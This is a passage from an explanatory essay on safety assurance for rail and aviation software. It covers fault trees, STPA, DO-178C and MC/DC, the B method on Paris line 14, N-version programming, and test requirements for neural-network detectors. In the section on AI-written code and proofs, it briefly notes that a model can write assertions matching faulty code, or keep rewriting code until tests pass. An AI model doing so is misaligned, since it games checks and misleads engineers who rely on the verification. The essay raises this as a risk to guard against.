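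The regulation excludes the same railways as the EU's safety directive, which currently leaves out metros. Metro projects still encounter the three routes in EN 50126, the general railway safety standard. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (2017) runs to 139 pages, which suggests that applying the numerical targets takes some interpretation. The rules may also change. *CSM Review vision document* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025) sets out the agency's first steps towards a review. In Britain, RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* is due for a further review towards the end of 2026, once an updated regulation is out.

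### A fault tree with two channels

A target applies to a whole failure condition, so engineers have to work out how reliable each part must be to meet it. One method is a fault tree, with the failure condition at the top and its possible causes below. If any one cause is enough, an OR gate joins them, and the probability of the result is very nearly the sum of their probabilities when these are small. If several causes must happen together, an AND gate joins them, and engineers can multiply their probabilities only if the causes are independent.

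Take an aircraft with two computer channels, either of which can control the elevators. Losing both in flight would be catastrophic, so the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, and a self-test confirms that both work before every one-hour flight. The probability of losing both on the same flight is then

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

which is ten times better than the limit.

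Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from something that disables both channels, such as a fault in a shared power supply or water leaking into the equipment bay. That happens at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. In the tree, this common cause bypasses the AND gate and goes straight to the OR gate at the top, so nothing multiplies it down:

10⁻⁷ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁷.

The design's failure rate is now 100 times the limit. The common cause accounts for 99.9% of that rate, so the obvious improvements don't help much.

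| Design | Separate failures | Common cause | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully independent channels | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Three channels, 1% shared by all | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Two channels ten times as reliable, 1% shared | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |

Adding a third channel would make almost no difference. With two channels, the designers would have to cut the failures that affect both to below 0.01% of all failures to meet the limit, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure a portion that small. This is partly why the FAA doesn't rely on calculation alone. It treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic.

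Manufacturers look for common causes of failure by inspecting each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, studying outside events such as lightning or a burst tyre, and checking whether supposedly independent parts share a specification, a design or a maintenance error. The A330's primary flight computers shared a filtering algorithm, so adding more computers that used it would have made no difference.

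Hidden failures also make redundancy less effective. If one channel in the example could fail unnoticed between inspections 1,000 hours apart, it would have up to a one-in-a-hundred chance of having already failed when the other did. The rate of losing both could then approach 10⁻⁷ per hour. Where a hidden failure combined with one other failure would be catastrophic, the FAA wants the probability of the hidden one to be no more than one in a thousand. In its worked example, a pair of failures has a combined probability of exactly one in a billion but still does not pass, because the hidden failure has a probability of four in a thousand.

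### Numbers for hardware, rigour for software

A fault tree needs a failure rate for each part. For hardware, manufacturers can get one by counting how often similar parts have failed in service. A mistake in conventional software is a systematic failure, so it has no comparable rate. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They rely instead on the development process, and the DAL sets how rigorous it must be.

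Testing cannot find every mistake in a complex system because, as the FAA acknowledges, nobody can determine all its possible states or run enough tests to cover them. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation, with more work where a failure would do more harm. The European railway regulation similarly requires a demonstrated failure rate for a technical system, along with safety and quality processes that control systematic failures to a matching standard.

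Level A therefore means that the developers have done the most demanding set of checks, not that the software will fail less than once in a billion hours. The calculated probability at the top of a fault tree normally leaves out software mistakes, so the true probability is higher by an unknown amount. This gap is serious because all five accidents described earlier involved systematic failures.

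Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a DAL and a numerical target for learned components, and notes that some regulatory publications already propose linking such targets to measured performance. A numerical target makes sense even though a network's mistakes are as systematic as those in conventional software. Developers expect some mistakes to remain, so careful development alone can't support a claim that the network is correct, but they can measure its error rate.

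Pai defines a network's probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is the probability of meeting that input in service, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The randomness comes from which scene the camera meets next. The same formula would fit a conventional program with a bug, but an engineer who knew which inputs triggered the bug would simply fix it.

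A neural network's failure rate depends on its operating conditions as well as on the network itself. Suppose a detector misses one person in a hundred at dusk and nobody in daylight. If 1% of its encounters with people happen at dusk, it misses one person in 10,000 overall. If a winter timetable raises that share to 20%, the same detector misses one in 500. A numerical target is therefore meaningful only for a stated operational design domain (ODD), including how often each condition occurs.

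Engineers also cannot put two such detectors under an AND gate and multiply their miss rates unless the detectors fail independently. If two networks each miss one person in 10,000, multiplying gives a combined rate of one in 100 million. But if dusk is a common cause that makes both networks miss the same people, the combined rate is still one in 10,000.

### Looking for unsafe commands

A fault tree can only contain causes that somebody thought of. It usually starts from something having broken, whereas Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. According to Leveson's *STPA Primer* (2013), many of the causes STPA finds involve no failure or unreliability.

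The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and draws the system as control loops, showing who or what commands each process and what information comes back. The analyst then identifies when each command would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe if it is missing, is given in the wrong situation, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could arise.

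A command to open a train's doors is unsafe while the train is moving or when there is no platform beside it, but the absence of that command is unsafe if the carriage is on fire. If the speed sensor is specified to report anything below 2 km/h as zero, and the door controller is specified to open the doors whenever the reported speed is zero, the doors of a train creeping into a station will open before it has stopped. No component has failed, so a list of component failures would not include this case. The remedy is a new requirement, for example that the brakes must be on before the doors can open.

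*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete. Thomas's *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* criticises fault trees for overlooking flawed requirements. The accidents described earlier give this criticism some support, since MCAS and the Qantas filter both did what their designs specified.

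Published comparisons favour STPA, but the evidence is weaker than the enthusiasm for it suggests. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from the ways each component can fail. They applied each technique to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance.

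| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of software safety requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The shares in the top row add up to 100%, so they appear to be portions of everything the groups wrote down. They can't show how many of the important requirements each technique found. The students also had little experience of safety analysis, and each technique was tested in only three group sessions. The experiment doesn't show what experienced analysts would miss, but it is decent evidence that beginners think of more software requirements with STPA, which took about a third more time than fault trees.

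Leveson, who developed STPA, led a more realistic comparison of it with the ARP4761 process, using an aircraft's wheel brakes. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, she and her colleagues found that STPA identified hazards that ARP4761 had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. In a 2014 review of the methods for VTT, a Finnish research centre, Teikari also reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods had ignored.

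Sceptics have found gaps in STPA too. In a mailing-list discussion, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, one contributor pointed out that Daniel Jackson had used Alloy, a tool for checking formal models, on an example from Leveson's own book and found things that STPA had missed. The contributor's group had also analysed the control loops of a well-known pressure-vessel example, turned the result into a fault tree, and judged it more complete than several published analyses, including Leveson's. This suggests that the benefit comes largely from thinking about control loops, whichever diagram the analyst draws afterwards.

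STPA can't replace the fault tree, because it gives no probabilities and can't show that a design meets the 10⁻⁹ target. It probably makes sense to use STPA early to find missing requirements, then fault trees to check the hardware. STPA should also suit learned components, since a network can miss a person even when nothing has broken.

### Assumptions about human response

In aviation, both the hourly limit and the DAL depend on the severity class, and the class often depends on what the pilots will do. Boeing's classification of MCAS as "major" is an example. Moving a failure condition from catastrophic to major raises the permitted hourly rate ten-thousandfold, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. It also lowers the DAL from A to C and lifts the ban on single failures. Later calculations are unlikely to expose a wrong class, because they all use the class as an input.

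The objection applies to more than one bad classification. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error. If the pilots can recognise the failure and the response doesn't overload them, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly, which in effect gives a human action a probability of 1 in a calculation that allows the hardware only one failure in a billion hours.

The FAA says manufacturers must test this assumption. In its 2024 guidance, which also carries out instructions Congress gave after the 737 MAX accidents, it tells them to verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew act late or not at all. If the crew's response is doubtful, manufacturers have to change the task or the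 system. Crew action can reduce the effect of a failure, but it shouldn't replace proper design.

Hazard classification has to assume some pilot response. Almost any failure becomes catastrophic if nobody flies the aircraft afterwards, so without that assumption the classes would no longer separate dangerous failures from routine ones. But checking the assumption requires a realistic scenario, and Boeing's simulator test left out the false sensor reading that made the real situation so confusing. A useful precaution is to classify each failure condition twice, with the expected response and with none, and to treat a difference of two classes as a reason to redesign.

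The European Commission allows a less demanding failure-rate target for a railway system when a barrier outside the system, whether equipment or an operating procedure, gives the same level of safety. A driver watching the track could be such a barrier. An obstacle detector that only assists the driver can therefore have a fairly modest target, but it needs a much stricter one if the railway later removes the driver.

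## Writing and checking conventional control software

Separate software standards, DO-178C in aviation and EN 50716 on European railways, set out the work that each development assurance level or SIL requires. Both rely on engineers being able to trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, which they can't do with a neural network.

### From requirement to code under DO-178C

The first DO-178 appeared in 1982 and the current edition, DO-178C, in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that airborne software meets the rules. DO-178C lists objectives, suggests activities for meeting them and describes the evidence to keep. Developers may propose other activities, but must meet every objective for their software's level.

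Developers work down from the system's requirements to the program in steps. The A330 filter from the Qantas accident would break down roughly like this:

| Step | Simplified example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Ignore false angle-of-attack readings |
| High-level software requirement | If one unit's value moves too far from the others, use a stored value for 1.2 seconds |
| Low-level requirement | The exact comparison, threshold, timer and stored variable |
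| Source code | The lines that compare, store and count |
| Executable object code | The compiled program loaded into the computer |

Developers record the links between these steps in both directions. They can then find requirements that were never coded, and code that meets no requirement and so may do something nobody asked for. Some requirements, possibly including the 1.2-second memory, come from a design choice rather than from the step above. Developers must send these "derived" requirements to the system's safety analysts, who otherwise might never learn of them.

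*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out what DO-178C requires at each level. The table lists the main requirements each level adds, starting with the least critical software.

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| D | High-level requirements agree with the system requirements, and the compiled program meets them and copes with abnormal inputs |
| C | Checks on low-level requirements, design and source code, and tests that run every statement |
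| B | Independent checks of many items, and tests that make every decision come out both true and false |
| A | More independent checks, and MC/DC (explained below) |

In independent checking, someone other than the author checks the work, because an author who has misread a requirement will probably misread it again. This helps less when the requirement is missing, as it was at Tsuen Wan.

### Structural coverage and MC/DC

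Under DO-178C, developers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run. Code that no test has reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the strictest of the three measures in the table above. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) defines it as showing, by running the program, that each condition in a decision independently and correctly affects the outcome.

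Suppose a train opens its doors when

(A or B) and C,

where A means that the train is at a platform, B that staff have ordered an evacuation, and C that the train has stopped. The last column of the table shows what happens if the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place.

| Test | A | B | C | Correct: (A or B) and C | Faulty: A or (B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | open | open |
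| 2 | true | true | false | shut | open |
| 3 | true | false | true | open | open |
| 4 | true | false | false | shut | open |
| 5 | false | true | true | open | open |
| 6 | false | true | false | shut | shut |
| 7 | false | false | true | shut | shut |
| 8 | false | false | false | shut | shut |

Tests 1 and 8 are enough for decision coverage because the doors open in one and stay shut in the other. But both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten C, and the train could then open its doors at full speed.

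MC/DC requires a pair of tests for each condition, in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it. Tests 3 and 7 do this for A, tests 5 and 7 for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C, so tests 3, 4, 5 and 7 are enough. The minimum for n conditions is n + 1 tests, according to the tool vendor LDRA, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

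Test 4 exposes the misplaced brackets, because the faulty code opens the doors of a moving train. Tests 3, 5, 6 and 7 also achieve full MC/DC for both the correct and the faulty code, but the faulty code gives the right answer in all four. Full MC/DC can therefore miss a dangerous mistake even in a decision with only three conditions. A tester working from the requirement would probably try a moving train at a platform anyway.

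Coverage also cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought of. If the doors should stay shut until the brakes are on as well, the code above is missing a fourth condition, and measuring coverage will not show that it is missing.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report an industry survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. The cost seems justified for level A software, because decision coverage can miss the loss of an entire condition.

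### The railway standard, EN 50716

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) is the text of EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 for signalling and EN 50657 for software on board trains. Countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The changes from EN 50128 are modest and include closer agreement with the general railway safety standards and new guidance on iterative development and modelling.

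EN 50716 also has developers trace requirements down to code and test each step. The biggest difference is that DO-178C mostly states what developers must show, while EN 50716 lists techniques and grades each one for each SIL, from mandatory to not recommended.

| | DO-178C | EN 50716 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Objectives grow from D to A | Same techniques for SIL 1 and 2, and for SIL 3 and 4 |
| Independence | Attached to particular objectives | Attached to people's roles |
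| Coverage at the top level | MC/DC | Several options, such as branch coverage with compound conditions, or path coverage |
| Formal proof | Covered in a supplement, DO-333 | Highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4, alongside testing |

A validator must authorise the software before it goes into operation. At SIL 3 and 4, the validator can't report to the project manager, who may be under pressure to deliver. A separate assessor must be organisationally independent of the whole project team.

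EN 50716 also has a full set of requirements for application data, such as the track layout. This suits suppliers, who often sell similar software to many railways and configure it for each one.

The standard marks machine learning as "not recommended" for SIL 1 to 4. Like EASA, CENELEC cites the lack of traceable requirements, and it adds that the training data probably won't represent every possible input. Code coverage is also much less informative for a neural network, because its program mainly multiplies and adds, with few decisions. Engineers may run nearly every line with a single image and still learn almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one.

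### Formal proof on Paris metro line 14

Testing covers only some of the possible inputs, but a proof can cover all of them if the mathematical model describes them correctly. Engineers used the B method for the safety-critical software of Paris's driverless line 14, the Meteor line, both on the trains and beside the track.

In the B method, engineers write down conditions that must always hold, called invariants. Take a simplified movement authority, where e is the point at which the authority ends, r is the rear of the train ahead and m is the safe distance between them. The invariant is

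e ≤ r − m.

Suppose an operation extends the authority by a distance d, after checking that e + d ≤ r − m. The engineers must prove that if the invariant holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards. The proof is trivial because the check guarantees the result. If the programmer forgets the check, the proof fails, regardless of test results. The engineers then add detail in stages, with a proof at each stage, until a tool can translate the result into ordinary code.

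Line 14 needed over 110,000 lines of B, which became about 86,000 lines in the programming language Ada. The small statements to be proved are called "proof obligations", and software proves most of them automatically. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* describes another B project, with 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 proof obligations. Engineers guided the proof tool by hand through 3.3% of them, which took 4.6 person-months. Mentre (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, gives a range of 3.3% to 8.1% for the share needing manual guidance, or 1,400 to 2,200 obligations, and says the engineers left none unproved. The upper figures, which appear to be for line 14, imply a total of about 27,000 obligations.

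Testing reportedly found no bugs in the software once the proofs were complete, and none had been found in service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes an official of the operator, RATP, who in 1998 called the software "almost perfect the first time". That is slightly weaker than "no bugs", and CLEARSY has a commercial interest because it sells the tool engineers use for B. Even so, more than 25 years of driverless service is good evidence that the software is safe, because a serious signalling accident in Paris would be hard to hide.

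The proofs covered only the models, so the engineers still needed the coded processors described earlier to catch hardware faults, and someone had to check the track data. The proofs also relied on assumptions about the world. In the example, if the train ahead rolls backwards, r gets smaller and the invariant can become false without any error in the program. The proof is useful only if the engineers thought of rollback and either modelled it or made m large enough to allow for it.

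Getting the requirements right also takes much of the work. The same figures for New York's Canarsie line list 28 person-months for putting the software requirements into formal notation, and nine each for refining them into code, guiding the proofs and testing.

### Voting and the Knight-Leveson experiment

Another approach is to accept that a program may contain mistakes and try to outvote them. Three computers calculate the same output, and a voter takes the answer that at least two agree on. If each fails on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about

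3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Running identical copies of a program on separate hardware works well for random hardware failures, but not for mistakes that the copies share. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore each write their own version of the program from the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

In 1986, Nancy Leveson, who also developed STPA, and John Knight tested whether programs that people develop independently also fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification without working together. The researchers then ran each version on a million test inputs.

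Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that separately written versions of a program were individually extremely reliable but failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. Some programmers had made equivalent errors, presumably because parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, different errors caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

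Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment's use of students and to its development method. Algirdas Avizienis, the best-known supporter, had suggested that combining several versions without the usual verification might cut costs while increasing reliability. Les Hatton later argued that a developer who can afford several versions should still build them, because voting among them is likely to be more reliable than a single version even when they share some failures. Critics replied that this depends on how much the benefit shrinks as the individual versions get better.

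The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose that a tenth of each version's failures occur on inputs where all three versions fail. The system then fails on about one input in 100,000, which is over 300 times the rate expected if failures were independent, but still a tenth of the rate for a single version. Developers can reasonably use different versions, as Airbus did on the A320, but they can't multiply the versions' failure rates to get the system's rate, or skip verification. Similarly, EN 50716 highly recommends diverse programming at SIL 3 and 4, but also approves a combination of techniques without it.

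Diverse programming does not protect against a wrong specification. If three teams each implement it correctly, their programs will produce the same wrong output, and the voter will accept it.

### What following the process shows

Most of the evidence that developers produce under DO-178C is a record of their work: reviews, links between requirements and code, and test results. Engineers disagree about how far such a record shows that the product is safe.

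Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. Nearly all of it concerned correctness, meaning that the software does what its requirements state. Correct software is safe only if a separate safety process has already put everything needed for safety into the requirements. If the requirements would put the aircraft into a hazardous state, following DO-178C may simply help developers implement them correctly.

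DO-178C seldom explains why meeting a given set of objectives is enough. Holloway and Graydon recall that the committee behind it broadly agreed on the objectives but not on the reasons for them. In workshop slides about the previous edition, which differs little from DO-178C, Rushby (2016) wrote, "We don’t really know why DO-178B worked".

The best defence of the process is that airliners have flown for decades with software written to these standards, and the aircraft accidents described earlier came from flawed designs that the code implemented faithfully. Rushby likewise traces several problems to faulty software requirements. This record is decent evidence that the process produces code that matches its requirements, but it is a poor guide to new kinds of software, because nobody knows which parts of the process were responsible for the success.

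Critics want developers to state the safety argument explicitly for each product, as a safety case does. That would make it easier to see which steps of the argument fail when, for example, a neural network replaces traceable code. But developers have an interest in making their own argument persuasive, and a fixed list of objectives is harder to evade. It is probably best to keep the list and add an explicit argument wherever the technology or the requirements are new.

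### Code and proofs written by AI

AI tools can now write code, tests and proofs for conventional software. Code written by a learned tool is still conventional software if it consists of explicit instructions that engineers can read and check. Because they can check the code, the tool needs less trust than a neural network on board would.

DO-178C requires developers to define and follow a coding standard, so *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) checked AI-written code against MISRA C++, a set of rules that restricts risky constructs. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) describes a system for car software in which a language model rewrites its code in response to static checks and integration tests. Passing a test is weaker evidence when the model has kept rewriting the code until it passed, so developers also need tests that are not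 used in this loop.

Other researchers use AI for verification. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4.0 written requirements for Lockheed Martin control software, together with the C code. The models turned the requirements into assertions, which are conditions the code must satisfy, and a separate tool called ESBMC checked the code against them. These models are now old, so any weaknesses they showed are weak evidence about current ones. But some risk will remain even with better models, because a model that sees the code can write an assertion that describes what the code does instead of what the requirement specifies. The check will then pass even if the code is wrong.

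*AutoFraming* (2026) uses language models to write "dynamic frames" for C code. A frame specifies which parts of memory a function may use or change. Without one, a proof tool can't establish that calling the function leaves the rest of memory unchanged. Writing these annotations by hand is tedious, so the task suits AI, especially since a proof tool can check the result.

Lower coding costs have also revived interest in voting between program versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have removed much of the cost of writing several versions. But the problem that Knight and Leveson found remains. Versions from one model, or from models with similar training data, could easily share mistakes, so developers would have to measure how often the versions fail together.

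Whether an AI tool needs qualification depends on how developers use it. According to the tool vendor Rapita Systems, a tool needs qualification under the companion standard DO-330 if developers rely on its output for a DO-178C objective without verifying that output. The FAA lists five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
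|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Automates a check that also justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Automates a check and might miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model seems unlikely to reach TQL-1, which requires much the same evidence about the tool as level A requires about flight software. As with other neural networks, its makers can't trace its behaviour to requirements. The practical solution is to leave the model unqualified and verify everything it writes. If it writes a proof, developers can qualify the much smaller conventional program that checks the proof. An AI reviewer is harder to accommodate, because it might miss an error and there may be no simple way to check its judgement.

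EN 50716 allows a similar approach. Developers who use a tool to generate code for SIL 1 to 4 need evidence that its output is correct or that other checks will detect its failures. They can get this evidence by verifying the output with an independent tool. They must also justify each new version of the tool, which could become tedious with models that change every few months. *Railway Applications* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes a draft amendment clarifying that the table marking AI as "not recommended" does not strictly apply to support tools. The amendment would leave the technical requirements unchanged.

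Making proofs easier will save less work than it might seem. In the Canarsie figures, proofs took nine of the 55 person-months listed, while writing the formal requirements took 28. AI could also help write the requirements, but people who understand trains would still have to decide whether they were right. Proofs about neural networks also depend on people judging whether the requirements are right.

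Proofs that are easy to produce would still let engineers check many more properties, including ones they now leave to testing. An AI could have proved that the original MCAS did what its design specified, and both 737 MAX aircraft would still have crashed. An attempt to prove that one false sensor reading could never make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly would have failed and exposed the flaw, but someone would first have had to think of asking for that proof.

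## Turning a safety target into requirements for a learned component

A fault tree can give an obstacle detector a maximum failure rate, but engineers still have to turn that rate into requirements they can train a network to meet and then check. In conventional software, they would break each requirement down until they could trace it to individual lines of code. They have to stop much earlier with a learned component, once they have described the conditions in which it must work and set a limit on its errors in those conditions.

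### Why the breakdown stops early

The requirement for the A330's filter broke down into a comparison, a threshold and a timer, but engineers have no such list of steps for a requirement to recognise a person on the track in an image. If they defined a person as an upright shape between one and two metres tall, for example, the rule would miss someone lying across the rails and might include a signal post.

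A single wrong answer also means less than it does in conventional software, because a learned component's requirement has to allow some errors. A detector that misses one person in a test may still meet its requirement. That depends on its error rate, and the measured rate depends on the mix of test images, as it did for the detector that missed people at dusk. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A competent tester would measure its accuracy as 94% if nine-tenths of the test images showed cats, but 86% if nine-tenths showed dogs.

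A usable requirement therefore has to state the conditions as well as the error rate. For a train, it might read: "In daylight, with visibility of at least one kilometre, detect a person at least one metre tall from 400 metres away or more, on at least 9,999 approaches out of 10,000." The figures are illustrative, but engineers can measure every part of such a requirement. They can't say which weights in the network meet it, so they have to check it by testing the network's behaviour.

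### The operational design domain

The stated conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a network that inspects photographs of welds. Experts set limits on the image's brightness and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30° either way and up to 5 millimetres out of position.

A railway is much harder to describe. Wiesbrock's model of a main line covers the type of line, the length and curvature of each piece of track, the signals and what they show, road crossings, weather, and nearby vehicles. It divides each quantity into classes, such as gentle and sharp curves. Ten properties with five classes each already give almost 10 million combinations.

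*Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) raises this "state explosion" as an objection to ODDs. It proposes listing operation in rain and operation in the dark as separate requirements, without adding one for rain in the dark. This shortens the list, but a detector that works in rain and in darkness may still fail when they occur together. Wiesbrock keeps the combinations and uses software to calculate the probability of each from simpler inputs, such as how common each type of weather is and how temperature depends on the season. Testers then choose scenes in proportion to those probabilities.

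Engineers also have to decide how finely to divide the conditions. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the detector is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class of conditions. "Snow" might have to be split into "snow on the ground" and "snow covering the object", because a detector could handle the first well and the second badly. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, which is a serious weakness when they calculate a failure rate.

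### From missed signs to missed images

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how to derive a requirement for a neural network from a safety target. In his example, a camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs, which mark areas the aircraft must not enter. The network examines each image, and conventional software counts the detections and decides whether to warn the pilots.

The pilots also look for the signs, so the safety assessment treats a missing warning as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so the system may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000.

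The network gets 12 images of each sign. That number depends on how far away the sign is when detection starts (85 metres at most), the aircraft's speed and the time it needs to stop. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking hard. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign.

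The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If each miss is independent of the others, the binomial formula gives

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs from i = 7 to i = 12. C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images contain the misses. There are 792 ways to choose 7 images out of 12, so with a miss rate of 10% the first term is

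792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵.

The other five terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, or about 5 missed signs in 100,000, which is a quarter of the limit. With a miss rate of 12.4% per image, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is just within the limit.

A network that is wrong one time in ten therefore seems good enough for a system that may be wrong only once in 5,000. This result depends heavily on how many detections the software needs to confirm a sign. If it needed only five, the network could miss the sign in about 17% of images, compared with about 8% if it needed seven. A lower threshold would probably cause more false alarms, which Pai leaves for later work. He acknowledges that leaving them out makes the requirements too optimistic.

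### Generalisation error and the number of test images

The 12.4% limit applies to images the network will process in service, most of which nobody has taken yet. The network's generalisation error is its error rate on these images, weighted by how often each kind occurs. When the only outcomes are detecting or missing a sign, Pai proves that this error equals the probability of failure defined earlier.

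Engineers can't know the generalisation error exactly, so they estimate it from a test set. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% in the test, which leaves a margin below 12.4% in case the test result is too favourable. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives the size of test needed. For n independent samples, the probability that the measured and true rates differ by more than ε is at most

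δ = 2e^(−2nε²).

Rearranging this gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai sets ε to half the margin, which is 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012, and δ to one in a thousand. The calculation is then

n ≥ ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.601 / 0.000288,

which rounds up to 26,393 samples. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is very unlikely to be above 11.2%.

Halving ε would require four times as many samples. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it holds for any distribution of errors. Pai notes that other methods could need fewer samples if their assumptions hold. A normal approximation, for instance, would require about 6,800 samples at a miss rate near 10%.

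The samples have to be independent and representative of the operational design domain (ODD). Taking 12 pictures on each of 2,200 approaches would give 26,400 pictures, but the 12 from one approach show the same sign in the same weather and light, so they contain much less information than pictures from 12 separate approaches.

### When the misses come together

The same problem affects the binomial formula, which treats the 12 images as 12 separate chances to see the sign. The camera takes them within about a second, so snow that covers the sign in the first image will still cover it in the twelfth.

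Suppose snow or something similar makes the network miss one sign in a thousand in every image, while it misses the other signs in 10% of images, independently. The failure rate is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻³,

which is more than five times the target. The average miss rate per image rises only from 10% to 10.09%. This change is far smaller than the tolerance of 1.2 percentage points in the test, so 26,393 images would almost certainly not reveal it.

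Signs that the network misses only some of the time also matter. The table includes a case in which the network detects one sign in a hundred only half the time, perhaps because of fog.

| Signs and misses | Average miss rate per image | Missed signs per 10,000 | Compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signs: 10% | 10.0% | 0.5 | A quarter |
| All signs: 12.4% | 12.4% | 2 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000: every image; the rest: 10% | 10.1% | 10.5 | 5 times |
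| 1 in 100: half of images; the rest: 10% | 10.4% | 39 | 20 times |

The fog case has a lower average miss rate than the case that just meets the target, yet the system misses about 20 times as many signs. The average miss rate per image is therefore not enough to show that the system is safe.

Pai accepts that the independence assumption is false because the images are correlated, but he defends it because he uses it only to set the requirements. He says engineers would have to verify the finished component with realistic, correlated images and must not use the binomial formula to do so. He also argues that the requirements meet the target by construction, since a network that misses at random lies somewhere between one that is always right and one that is always wrong.

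The argument about verification is convincing, because one of his requirements directly limits missed signs to fewer than 2 in 10,000. The network in the snow example would fail that requirement even if its average per image looked acceptable. But the argument from construction is weak, because that network is also neither always right nor always wrong, yet it misses far more signs than a network with random errors and the same average. The 10% figure is a useful goal for the team training the network, but the evidence for safety has to come from the network's performance over whole approaches to signs.

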